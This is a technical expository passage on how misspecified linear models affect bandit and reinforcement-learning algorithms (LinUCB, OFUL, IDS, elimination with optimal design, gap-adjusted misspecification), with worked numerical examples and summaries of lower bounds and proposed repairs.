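Bian and Tan (2024), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, tested a simpler way to price information on the three-arm problem. Their LinIMED algorithms calculate an index for each arm and play the arm with the lowest. If an arm's estimated gap is Δ and its interval has half-width r, the index is

Δ²/r² + log(1/r²).

The first term resembles the ratio in IDS, and the second favors arms the agent is uncertain about. In the simplest version, LinIMED-1, the arm with the highest estimated reward gets only the second term.

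Suppose the best arm's half-width is 0.02, which gives it an index of 7.8. An optimist would stop choosing the informative arm when that arm's half-width falls to about 1. LinIMED-1 keeps choosing it until its half-width is about 0.41, by which time the agent can rule out a θ₂ above 1/2.

Bian and Tan ran each algorithm ten times for a million rounds, with α = 2 and ε set to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. All three LinIMED versions had much lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, and LinIMED-3 did about as well as IDS. Ten runs is a small sample, but the ranking matches what theory predicts. Bian and Tan have not proved that their algorithms reach the lowest possible regret in the long run.

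Kirschner and colleagues had earlier compared IDS with LinUCB on the same problem, with ε = 0.01 and 100 runs of a million rounds. IDS had clearly lower regret, and by about 100,000 rounds its regret was growing at the optimal rate. SOLID, an algorithm that tracks the lower bound, reached that rate after about 10,000 rounds. The regret of a version of SOLID tuned to do better in the short run grew faster than the optimal rate, and they could not explain why. On problems with six arms in random directions, LinUCB did about as well as IDS, and SOLID did worse. The advantage over optimism therefore depends on having an arm that is both bad and unusually informative.

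### In defence of optimism

The negative result applies to a fixed problem as n goes to infinity. With fewer rounds, the informative arm may not be worth trying. The table gives the two long-run formulas for α = 2, ε = 0.01 and unit noise, and the loss from playing the close arm in every round.

| Rounds | 8 log n | 200 log n | Close arm in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 1,382 | 10 |
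| 10,000 | 74 | 1,842 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 2,303 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 111 | 2,763 | 10,000 |

An agent that always plays the close arm loses less than 8 log n when there are fewer than about 7,000 rounds. With fewer than about 250,000 rounds, the 200 log n formula implies more plays of the close arm than there are rounds, so it overstates how much an optimist can lose by playing that arm. Kirschner and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 1, which makes the long-run differences appear in about a tenth as many rounds.

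Optimism also remains close to optimal in the worst case. If ε is tiny, the optimist may never learn which arm is best, but it hardly matters which of the two it plays. Its loss on the close arm is at most εn, and at most roughly (2/ε) log n. The smaller of these limits is greatest when ε = √(2 log n / n). For a million rounds, that ε is about 0.005, and the loss is at most about 5,300, or 0.005 per round. In the worst case over all linear bandits with many arms, no algorithm can improve on LinUCB's d√n rate by more than logarithmic factors.

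Lattimore and Szepesvári accept that both optimism and Thompson sampling are nearly optimal by this measure, but object that it hides differences between individual problems. Knowing that an agent will lose at most a few thousand units over a million rounds of the three-arm problem is little help in judging whether it could have lost only about a hundred.

### Reliance on the linear model

The informative arm helps the agent choose between the other two only because all three share the same weights. Suppose the close arm's true reward is 1.01 instead of 0.99, perhaps because a little hard pressure helps when combined with gentle pressure. An agent that tracks the lower bound would try the informative arm about 110 times in a million rounds, conclude that hard pressure is worthless, and settle on (1, 0), losing 0.01 in every later round.

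Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm switches to UCB if its estimates change too much, but that safeguard would not help here. A linear model fits the rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) perfectly, so more trials of those two arms would never reveal the error. IDS can make the same mistake because in the long run it also explores only with the informative arm. The guarantee for Estimation-to-Decisions likewise assumes that the model class contains the true model.

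An agent that keeps a separate average for each of the three arms would find that the close arm is better. But it doesn't use the linear model, so its regret is 202 log n when 8 log n would have been possible. SquareCB also relies on its regression model to estimate the gaps, but it never stops trying the close arm, so its data would at least include the rewards that are inconsistent with the model.

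## How a small approximation error becomes a large loss

When the linear model underrates the close arm in the three-arm problem, the agent loses about ε per round, where ε again denotes the approximation error. With more features and more actions, the loss can be many times larger than ε. Any learner, optimistic or not, can suffer this larger loss.

### One rewarding action among a million

Suppose a robot can choose among a million grips. One earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and there is no noise. With no other information, the robot has to try the grips one by one, and it finds the right one after about 500,000 attempts on average. Now suppose the robot also has a list of features for each grip, and knows that some weighted sum of the features predicts every grip's reward to within 0.1. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient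 Reinforcement Learning?* that this knowledge may not help at all.

Their construction gives each grip a feature vector of length 1 and makes every two vectors nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −0.1 and 0.1. The weight vector is the feature vector of the rewarding grip, so the predicted reward of that grip is exactly 1, which is correct. Every other grip has a predicted reward between −0.1 and 0.1 and a true reward of 0, so ε is at most 0.1. The same features would fit equally well if any other grip were the rewarding one, so each failed attempt rules out only the grip the robot just tried.

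A space with d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular vectors, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapts the construction to bandits, using a lemma that guarantees k unit vectors with pairwise inner products of at most ε in absolute value when d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε². For a million grips and ε = 0.1, this is 8 × 13.8155/0.01, or 11,053 features when rounded up. Random unit vectors usually work, because the inner product of two of them with that many features has a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so 0.1 is more than ten standard deviations from the mean.

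If the linear model were exact, the robot could learn all the weights from 11,053 trials of suitably chosen grips. With an error of up to 0.1, it has about a 1.1% chance of finding the right grip in the same number of trials.

### Are the features to blame?

Van Roy and Dong (2019) objected in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* that the features in this example are uninformative. Someone could generate them at random before deciding which grip earns the reward, so they can't help anyone find that grip. The small ε is misleading because even useless features fit well if there are enough of them.

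Van Roy and Dong distinguish the hard problems from the easy ones by the size of ε√d. The construction requires ε√d to be at least √(8 ln k), which is about 10.5 for a million actions. If ε√d is at most 0.01, their algorithm quickly finds an action within 1/4 of the best. It repeatedly tries the action about which the remaining candidate models disagree most. A small error with few features is possible only if the features contain information about the rewards.

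This explains the negative result but does not refute it. Du and colleagues had already pointed out that almost any choice of features makes their problem hard. They also noted that features often come from the last layer of a neural network, where d can be large. With 10,000 features, Van Roy and Dong's condition requires ε to be 0.0001 or less.

### Choosing which actions to test

Lattimore and colleagues proved that an agent can always keep its loss to order ε√d if it chooses its test actions well. The agent tests a small set of actions, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It chooses the test actions by optimal experimental design, which minimizes the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. This requires only the features, so the agent can plan its tests before seeing any rewards.

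For the straight line fitted to x², the optimal design tests x = −1 and x = 1 equally often. The fitted line is then flat at height 1, and its largest error is 1, at x = 0. With data only from the right half, the fitted line was off by about 2.17 at x = −1.

The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Suppose there are 100 features and ε = 0.01, and the agent tests 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. From each test, the agent learns one weight with an error of up to 0.01. An untested action whose features all equal 0.1 also has a feature vector of length 1. If all the weights are too high by 0.01, its predicted reward is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.01, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Repeating the tests doesn't help because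 these errors are not noise.

For the general case, let ρ(a) be the share of tests that go to action a, let e(a) be the model's error there, and let G = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ. The model's errors at the test actions change the prediction for an action b by Σ ρ(a)e(a)bᵀG⁻¹a. Since no error exceeds ε, the size of this change is at most

ε Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b).

The inequality holds because an average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best design makes the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b equal to d. No design can make that value smaller, because the average of bᵀG⁻¹b over the test actions is always d.

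A design with few test actions can keep the largest value below 2d. With the model's own error at b included, every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. The agent may overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best one, so its loss is at most twice this amount. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ε√d is 0.1, but the full guarantee is a loss of at most about 0.30. The agent needs at most 627 test actions, even if there are a billion to choose from.

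The factor √d does not appear in ordinary prediction problems. If the data and the future cases come from the same distribution, the average squared error of a linear fit approaches order ε² as the data grow. But an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value is likely to pick one whose prediction is too high, so a small average error does not guarantee a small loss.

Some features avoid the factor too. Lattimore and colleagues define λ as the largest possible ratio between the size of a weighted sum of features on any action and its largest size on the tested actions. A suitable fit has an error of at most ε(1 + 2λ). For a straight line tested at both ends, λ is 1, because the line is never further from zero in the middle than at the end furthest from zero. With the million grips, λ is at least 10 as long as one grip remains untested. If the weights equal that grip's features,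 the weighted sum is 1 for that grip and at most 0.1 in size for all the others.

### The gap between the limits

The hidden-action construction also works with smaller rewards. With k actions, it can hide a reward of ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln k)), which an agent loses if it doesn't find the right action. The table compares this loss with the guarantee for a million actions and ε = 0.01.

| Features | Reward the construction can hide | ε√d | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
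|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 1.00 | 2.85 |

Both limits grow with √d, so the theory has the right rate, but they differ by a factor of about 30. With 100 features, the construction can't hide a reward larger than ε. With 10,000 features, the guarantee is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Guaranteeing a smaller loss can require far more trials. With 1,000 features and enough actions, the lower bound is 74 trials for a loss below 5ε, about 530,000 for a loss below 3ε, and about 18 trillion for a loss below 2ε. The true numbers could be much higher.

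### Regret over many rounds

For a bandit problem with noise, Lattimore and colleagues use the same design in phases. In each phase, the agent computes a design for the actions it has not yet eliminated, tests them, and drops those whose estimated reward is well below the highest. Each phase is about twice as long as the last. With k actions and n rounds, the regret is of order

√(dn log k) + εn√d log n.

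The detailed version of the bound has log(nk) in the first term. The first term bounds the loss from learning when the linear model is correct, and the second bounds the loss added by the model's errors. The factor log n appears because in each phase the agent may eliminate the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by order ε√d. An agent that knows ε can avoid this by eliminating actions more cautiously.

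With a million actions, d = 100 and a known ε of 0.01, the first term is about 0.037 per round after a million rounds and 0.0037 after 100 million, ignoring constants. The second term stays at 0.1 per round, so the bound on total regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses this elimination algorithm as a component.

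The construction gives a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. On the worst problem, any algorithm loses at least the hidden reward in every round until it has had time to try about half of the actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms for this setting all have linear regret, and that a loss proportional to ε in each round is unavoidable. An agent could eventually ignore the features and average the rewards for each action separately, but with a million actions this takes many millions of rounds.

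The elimination algorithm works without knowing ε, but then the agent cannot tell how good its chosen action is. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), where ε is instead a tolerance for near-best arms, considers agents that must identify good arms with a stated confidence. Such an agent gains effectively nothing from the linear model if it has no upper limit on the model's error. The same is true if the limit exceeds a threshold, which is never more than the difference between the best and worst arms' rewards, because the lower bound on the number of trials is then the same as without features.

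### How planning multiplies the error

In an MDP, a small error can affect many decisions. Lattimore and colleagues study an agent that can use a simulator to sample the result of any action in any state. They assume that the features fit the action values of every policy to within ε, and analyze approximate policy iteration. In this method, the agent chooses a set of state-action pairs by optimal design and runs simulations from each to estimate the value of its current policy. It then fits the feature weights to these estimates, switches to the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state, and repeats.

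The final policy's loss is at most of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps, arises because errors in evaluating successive policies accumulate, and the other because the final policy may choose a slightly worse action at every step. With γ = 0.99, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, ignoring constants. No policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is useless here even though ε is only a ten-thousandth of that maximum.

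Lattimore and colleagues believed the square was unavoidable. Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs*, reduced the bound to ε√d/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example. One earlier algorithm was as accurate but needed more queries to the simulator. The 2022 method changes an action only when the lower estimate for the new action is above the upper estimate for the old one. If estimates are accurate to within 2 units, and the old action is estimated at 50 and a new one at 53, ordinary policy iteration would switch. The 2022 method keeps the old action, because its true value could be as high as 52 and the new action's as low as 51. The agent is cautious about changing its policy even though it can still collect data.

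An efficient planner cannot avoid the remaining factors. In the worst case, guaranteeing a loss of at most α takes a number of queries exponential in dε²/(α²(1 − γ)²), so dividing α by ten multiplies the exponent by 100.

Du and colleagues' original construction is itself an MDP. Suppose a robot turns left or right 20 times and ends in one of about a million states, only one of which has a reward. If the states have nearly perpendicular features, a linear model can approximate the values of every policy, but the number of attempts the robot needs still grows exponentially with the number of turns. This holds even if the robot knows where every turn leads, because all it has to learn is which state has the reward.

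Even an exact linear fit is not always enough. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, assume that the optimal policy's action values are exactly linear, but make no such assumption about other policies. They show that the number of queries can still be exponential in either the number of features or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. In their example, each state has a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular features. At the first step the best action is much better than the others, but finding it directly means searching through all of them. At the last step its advantage is exponentially small, and noise in the rewards hides it. (If neither the rewards nor the transitions are random, an exact fit of the optimal values is enough, as Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013.)

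### When only a few features matter

Lattimore and colleagues were only "modestly optimistic" that sparsity would help. A linear model is sparse if only s of its d weights are nonzero. The agent does not know which ones. Dong and Yang (2023) proved in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that sparsity can remove the factor √d. Their algorithm lists candidate models, each consisting of s features and their weights. It then finds an action for which two candidates predict clearly different rewards, tries it, and discards a candidate whose prediction was wrong. The loss is of order ε, and the number of trials is of order (d/ε)ˢ.

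This number is polynomial in d when s is fixed, but it can still be very large. With 100 features, of which two matter, and ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs at most about 800 million trials. If a robot has a million grips and rewards are noiseless, trying every grip would take far fewer trials than that. A second algorithm has a loss of order ε√s and needs at most about 74,000 trials in this case. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the optimal design, which needs only 627 trials. Sparsity is therefore most useful when d is very large and s is very small. Dong and Yang also prove that if the allowed loss grows more slowly than sε, the number of trials must be exponential in s in the worst case.

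In MDPs, sparsity removes √d but not the effect of the horizon. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) considers episodes of H steps with a total reward of at most 1. A natural approach, learning the last step first and working backward, can double the error at every step, which over 20 steps would multiply it by about a million. Even with a single feature, estimating every action's reward to within less than 2ε requires trying at least 90% of the actions.

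The paper's own algorithm keeps a separate set of candidate weights for each step and discards those whose predictions are inconsistent with the later rewards. Its loss is at most 2εH, plus terms that shrink with more data and a finer grid of candidates. With ε = 0.01 and H = 20 steps, 2εH is 0.4.

No efficient algorithm can improve on a loss of order Hε by more than a logarithmic factor, because rewards of size ε can be indistinguishable from approximation error. The example that proves this divides the episode into blocks of several steps, and in each block only one sequence of actions earns ε. The linear model fits equally well whichever sequence earns the reward, so finding the right one takes a number of attempts exponential in the length of the block. An agent that finds none of these sequences loses ε in every block.

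## Optimistic algorithms run on a wrong model, and their repairs

LinUCB and OFUL compute their confidence intervals as if the linear model were exact, and use those intervals to decide which actions to try. When the model is wrong, an interval can narrow around the wrong value, and the agent may then permanently stop trying the best action.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Suppose a robot's grip has three pressure settings, x = −1, 0 and 1, with mean rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The robot models the mean reward as a straight line in x. The best line is flat at 0.55, so ε is only 0.05.

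If the robot uses the two outer settings equally often, its fitted line approaches a height of 0.5. After t rounds, the robot's interval for the middle setting extends β/√t above and below that height. The table uses β = 2.716.

| Rounds | Interval for the middle setting | Contains the true mean, 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.228 to 0.772 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.414 to 0.586 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.473 to 0.527 | no |
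| 1,000,000 | 0.497 to 0.503 | no |

The interval shrinks because the noise averages out, but its center stays 0.1 too low, so from round 738 on it excludes the true mean. The regret argument for optimism then fails, because it assumes that the best action's upper bound is at least its true mean. After 10,000 rounds the intervals for the outer settings are only 0.077 wide, yet the robot still loses 0.1 per round.

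An optimistic robot would avoid the middle setting even in the early rounds. On any straight line, the middle value is the average of the two outer values, so one of the outer settings always has the higher upper bound, whatever the results from the middle setting. Suppose the robot first tries each setting 100 times and gets averages of exactly 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which favor the middle setting. The fitted line is still flat at 0.533, so the robot goes back to the outer settings, and their results pull the line down toward 0.5.

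Over a million rounds, the robot loses about 100,000 units. Plain UCB, which keeps a separate average for each setting, would lose at most about 4,900.

### One badly predicted arm

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, proved that this weakness extends beyond optimistic algorithms. Any algorithm with regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, on every problem that fits the linear model must have regret that grows linearly in T on some problem where a single arm departs from the model.

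The proof is based on how often an algorithm tries each arm. For example, a linear problem might have five features, a million rounds and 1,001 arms, one with a mean reward near 1 and the rest with means near 0. If an algorithm's regret is d√T, or 5,000, it tries the 1,000 poor arms about 5,000 times in total, so at least one of them gets no more than five trials on average. If that arm's mean is then raised until it is the best, and the other arms stay the same, the algorithm can detect the change only by trying that arm, which it rarely does. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, it behaves as before and misses the best arm in almost every round.

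The theorem does not apply to plain UCB, which lacks the d√T guarantee. UCB's regret bound of order √(KT), about 32,000 here, is loose enough to let it try every arm more often. An agent cannot have both the full benefit of linear features and protection against a single exceptional arm. But the construction needs a number of arms that grows like √T, and it moves one arm's mean by nearly the full range of rewards, so it does not show that an agent with ten arms, or with a small ε, must fail in this way.

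Ghosh and colleagues also give an example with two arms and one feature. In a version with different numbers, a conveyor has speeds 1 and 10. In the model, earnings are proportional to speed, but the true earnings per round are −0.1 at speed 1 and 1 at speed 10. Suppose a technician runs the conveyor at speed 1 for 800 rounds before OFUL takes over.

The estimated weight is then −0.1, and its interval extends 0.096 to either side. Even the most favorable weight, −0.004, is negative, so the model predicts a larger loss at speed 10 than at speed 1. OFUL stays at speed 1, and each further round there narrows the interval around −0.1. It loses 1.1 per round, about six times ε (0.18). Tests chosen by optimal design would guarantee a loss of at most 0.88.

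This failure depends on the early run at speed 1. If it had started without any data, OFUL would have tried speed 10 first and stayed there. The proof by Ghosh and colleagues likewise assumes that the agent almost always plays the worse arm at the beginning. An agent that inherits data from an earlier system could easily start with data mostly from the worse arm.

### Testing whether the model is linear

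The remedy that Ghosh and colleagues propose, Robust Linear Bandit, tests the linear model once and then chooses an algorithm. With d features, it works as follows:

1. Try d arms k times each and fit the weights to the results.
2. Use the fitted weights to compute an interval for the mean reward of one further arm.
3. Try that arm k times and compute a second interval from its own results.
4. If the two intervals overlap, run OFUL from then on. Otherwise, ignore the features and run plain UCB.

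For the three pressure settings, the robot would test the outer two, predict 0.5 for the middle, and find that the middle earns 0.6. With β = 2.716, it needs about 2,150 trials of each setting before the intervals typically separate. Ghosh and colleagues also multiply both intervals by √(log k) to make errors rarer, which raises the number of trials to about 21,500 per setting. The robot would then lose about 4,300 units in total during the test, far less than the 100,000 it would lose by staying with the linear model for a million rounds.

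The test works only if the errors are widespread, meaning that for most choices of d + 1 arms, a fit through d of them misses the last one by at least some fixed amount. If only one arm in 1,000 deviates from the linear model and there are 20 features, a random choice of 21 test arms includes it about 2% of the time. Otherwise, the agent would most likely accept the linear model and run OFUL. The theorem about a single altered arm implies that no test can fix this without giving up the d√T rate.

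Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on ratings from a Yahoo! web search dataset, which they grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. The best linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst, while the average reward was 1.13. With 70 trials per test arm, the test took 3,570 rounds, and the agent correctly switched to UCB. With only 10 trials per arm, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, so the agent ran OFUL and had high regret. An agent that tests too little is therefore likely to accept a wrong model.

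### Widening the confidence set

Another remedy keeps the linear model but makes the intervals wide enough to allow for its errors. Let V be the sum of xxᵀ over the feature vectors x of all actions taken so far, and let u(a) = √(aᵀV⁻¹a). In an ordinary bandit u(a) is 1/√n, so LinUCB's half-width β u(a) generalizes the familiar β/√n. The widened half-width is

(β + ε√t) u(a) + ε.

The last ε covers the best-fitting model's error at a. The term ε√t covers the bias in the estimated weights caused by the model's errors at past actions. If all t observations are of one action and each is too high by ε, their average is also too high by ε, however large t is. Since u(a) is then 1/√t, its multiplier has to be ε√t for the product to stay at ε. For any other mix of actions, the bias is at most ε√t u(a), because the sum of squares of a least-squares fit cannot exceed that of the errors it is fitted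 to, which is at most ε²t.

On the conveyor, the widened interval for the weight extends 0.096 + 0.182 = 0.278 to either side of −0.1. The most favorable weight is now 0.178, so OFUL tries speed 10. It keeps choosing that speed because the widened interval always contains the best-fitting weight, 0.082, and any positive weight makes the higher speed look better.

Widening does not improve the robot's choice among the three pressure settings. It keeps 0.6 inside the interval for the middle setting, but it widens the intervals for the outer settings even more, so an optimistic robot still never tries the middle and still loses 0.1 per round. The widened set is certain to contain the best-fitting model, but here that model is a flat line, which predicts the same value for every setting. With widening, the robot's loss is again guaranteed to be no larger than the width of the chosen action's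 interval.

Using that limit adds a regret term of order ε√d T. The values of u for the chosen actions add up to at most order √(dT) over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, and each is multiplied by ε√T. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, the term is about 0.045 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* credits Lattimore and colleagues with showing that LinUCB with a modified interval reaches the same rate as their elimination algorithm. No other choice of interval could remove the ε√d T term in the worst case, because of the lower bound from the hidden-action construction.

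The agent also has to know ε. If it assumes too small a value, the set can still eventually exclude the best-fitting model. If it assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.01, it keeps trying poor actions it could have ruled out, and its regret bound is about ten times higher than necessary.

### When the agent does not know ε

An agent can also run several learners that assume different values of ε and find out which does best. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use such a method in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, building on work by Foster, Gentile and colleagues from 2020. Each learner is a linear version of SquareCB, in which the parameter γ controls how strongly an arm's estimated gap affects its chance of being chosen. A learner that assumes an error of ε′ keeps γ at or below √d/ε′, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, the limit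 is 447 for an assumed error of 0.01 and 45 for 0.1, so a learner that assumes a larger error explores more.

The assumed errors double from one learner to the next, so one of them is always within a factor of two of the true ε. Covering every value from one in a million up to 2 takes about 22 learners. A master algorithm called CORRAL picks one learner at random in each round, takes the action it recommends, and shifts probability toward the learners whose recommendations have earned more reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order d√T + ε√d T, which is the rate an agent could get if it were given ε.

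Hu and colleagues apply this to a reward model that changes over time. If the weights drift by a total distance P_B during a block of rounds, and no feature vector is longer than 1, the weights from the start of the block give a fixed model with an error of at most P_B. The agent can therefore treat drift as misspecification, discard its data at the end of each block and start again. Shorter blocks keep the error smaller, but the agent spends more rounds relearning.

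Ignoring the number of features, the regret over T rounds is of order T/√B + BP, where B is the number of rounds in a block and P is the total drift. With a million rounds and P = 1, the best block length is about 6,300 rounds, and the bound is about 18,900, or 0.019 per round. The agent no longer needs to know ε, but it needs to know P to choose that block length. Hu and colleagues note that another layer of learners can choose it instead, though this adds some regret.

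*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* finds that not knowing ε still adds a logarithmic factor for the elimination algorithm when the set of available actions changes from round to round as a Markov chain.

A master algorithm can also choose between LinUCB and plain UCB throughout, instead of relying on one early test. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this approach in a problem where certain arms, built as mixtures, are known to fit the model exactly. Plain UCB handles those arms, and LinUCB handles the rest. The work describes the resulting algorithm as less practical than a simpler version that has to assume there is no misspecification.

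### Problems that ordinary LinUCB can handle

A uniform limit such as ε treats an error at a terrible action as seriously as the same error at the best one. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead allow the error at each action to be proportional to how bad the action is. Let f₀ be the true mean reward and f\* its maximum. A model f satisfies their condition, gap-adjusted misspecification, if for some ρ below 1

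|f(a) − f₀(a)| ≤ ρ(f\* − f₀(a)) for every action a.

The right-hand side is zero at the best action, so the model has to be exact there. In one of their examples, the model is the line 0.75x + 0.5, and the best action is x = 2, where both the line and the true reward equal 2. At x = 1, the true reward is 0 and the line gives 1.25. The error of 1.25 is large, but the action's gap is 2, so a ρ of 0.7 allows errors up to 1.4.

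Under this condition, an agent that learns to choose better actions also gets better data, because the model's errors at the actions it takes shrink along with its losses. Liu and colleagues use this to bound the bias in the estimated weights by the agent's past losses. If ρ is small enough, the bias accounts for less than half of the squared radius of the confidence set, so the set still contains the right model. Unmodified LinUCB then has regret of order √T/(1 − ρ), up to logarithmic factors. If ρ is larger, the bound on the bias compounds, and the proof would need a confidence set that grows exponentially with time.

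The requirement that ρ be small enough is strict. When the scale constants are 1, the limit on ρ is 1/(8d√(log(1 + T/d))). For two features and a million rounds, this is about 0.017, so the model's error at an action with a gap of 0.5 must be less than 0.009. Liu and colleagues note that 1/√(log T) is still about 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases. Their figure leaves out the factor 1/(8d), which reduces it to about 0.012 for two features.

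Their 2025 extension, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, uses a modified elimination algorithm instead of LinUCB and allows ρ up to 1/(16√d) for any number of rounds. With d = 100 features, the limit is about 0.006, compared with 0.0004 for LinUCB over a million rounds. Liu and colleagues had conjectured that some algorithm would work for every ρ below 1, but both limits are far smaller.

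Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, identify problems in which the errors can be much larger but the fitted model still ranks the best action first, however often the agent has tried each action. Suppose two arms have true mean rewards of 20 and 18, and the model predicts each reward by multiplying the arm's single feature, 3 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, by a fitted weight. Data from arm 1 alone give a weight of 20/3, or about 6.7, data from arm 2 alone give 18, and any mixture gives a weight in between. All these weights are positive, so the model always correctly predicts a higher reward for arm 1.

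Here ε is 8.5, more than four times the gap between the arms, and LinUCB still learns to choose the better one. Suppose the rewards are swapped, so that arm 1 earns 18 and arm 2 earns 20. The possible weights then run from 6 to 20, and all of them still favor arm 1, so LinUCB loses 2 in reward in almost every round. Since ε has risen only from 8.5 to 10.5, its size is a poor guide to whether LinUCB will learn to choose the better arm in these two problems.

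With d features, every possible fit is a weighted average of the fits that pass exactly through d arms, so only those need checking. If all of them rank the best arm first, with some margin for noise, LinUCB has regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. A mostly greedy agent that picks a random arm with probability 1/√t also has regret of order √T. But the check requires the true rewards, so an agent cannot use it in advance to find out whether its problem is safe. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, there are also more than 10⁴¹ fits to check. The three pressure settings fail the check because no line peaks at the middle setting.

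### Wrong assumptions about noise

An optimistic algorithm can also fail when it models the mean rewards correctly but makes wrong assumptions about the noise. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms that attain the logarithmic regret bound of Lai and Robbins exactly. One of them is KL-UCB, which computes its upper bounds from Kullback–Leibler divergences. If it assumes normal rewards with variance 1, its upper bound for an arm tried n times by round t is the arm's sample mean plus √(2 log t / n).

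Suppose the best arm has a mean of 1 and the other arm a mean of 0. In a million rounds, the bonus for an arm with one trial never exceeds 5.26, so if the best arm's first reward is below about −5.26, the agent never tries it again. The probability of this is about 2 in 10 billion if the arm's variance is 1, as the algorithm assumes, but about 1 in 1,100 if the variance is 4. An agent that abandons the best arm this way loses nearly a million units, so with variance 4 this one event adds about 880 units to the expected regret, while the Lai–Robbins bound for the assumed variance is 28.

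In general, Fan and Glynn show that expected regret can grow as Tʳ, where r approaches 1 as the best arm's variance grows relative to the assumed variance. Rewards correlated over time have a similar effect because runs of bad luck last longer. In both cases, large losses most likely begin with poor early results from the best arm, after which the agent rarely tries it.

Even when their assumptions are correct, these algorithms have a small chance of very large regret. The probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to the largest possible regret. An agent that minimizes expected regret as far as possible explores too little to correct rare bad starts.

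The repair is to explore more. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the probability of a regret above x fall at least about as fast as 1/x^(1+b). In the example, exploring four times as much doubles the bonus to 10.5. The probability of a disastrous first reward from the arm with variance 4 then falls to about 4 in a billion, so such a reward adds almost nothing to expected regret. The ordinary logarithmic regret rises about fourfold, from 28 to 110. As with ε, choosing how much to explore requires some idea of how wrong the agent's assumptions might be, because the amount needed depends on the true variance.

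### Errors averaged over the states an agent reaches

In an MDP, a limit on the worst error over all states and actions is especially strict, since a model may be wrong about states that no policy is likely to visit. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a local measure, ζ. For every policy, the model's average error over the states and actions that policy visits must be at most ζ. The averages of the error's second, third and fourth powers must be at most ζ², ζ³ and ζ⁴.

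Li and Yang's optimistic algorithms use a widened confidence set. After k episodes of H steps, its radius includes an allowance for bias of order ζ√(kH), which matches ε√t because kH is the number of steps so far. Li and Yang prove that the agent is optimistic on average over the states that the best policy visits. The set cannot guarantee optimism in every state, since the error in some states may be huge. The regret over K episodes is of order √K + ζK, multiplied by a polynomial in H and the complexity of the model class.

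Suppose a model's error is 1 in a corner of the warehouse and zero elsewhere, and no policy spends more than one step in 10,000 in the corner. The worst-case error is 1, and the average error is at most 0.0001. But the fourth-power condition requires ζ to be at least 0.0001^(1/4) = 0.1. In the linear case, the misspecification term per episode is dH²ζ, ignoring constants. With d = 10 features and H = 20 steps, this is 4,000ζ. The largest possible reward in an episode is 20, so the bound is informative only if ζ is below 0.005. Every policy would then have to spend less than one step in a billion in the corner.

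The condition also covers every policy, including those the agent would never choose. If some policy could drive the robot straight to the corner and keep it there, ζ would be close to 1. The local measure therefore helps with states that are hard to reach, but not with states the agent could reach easily and has no reason to visit.

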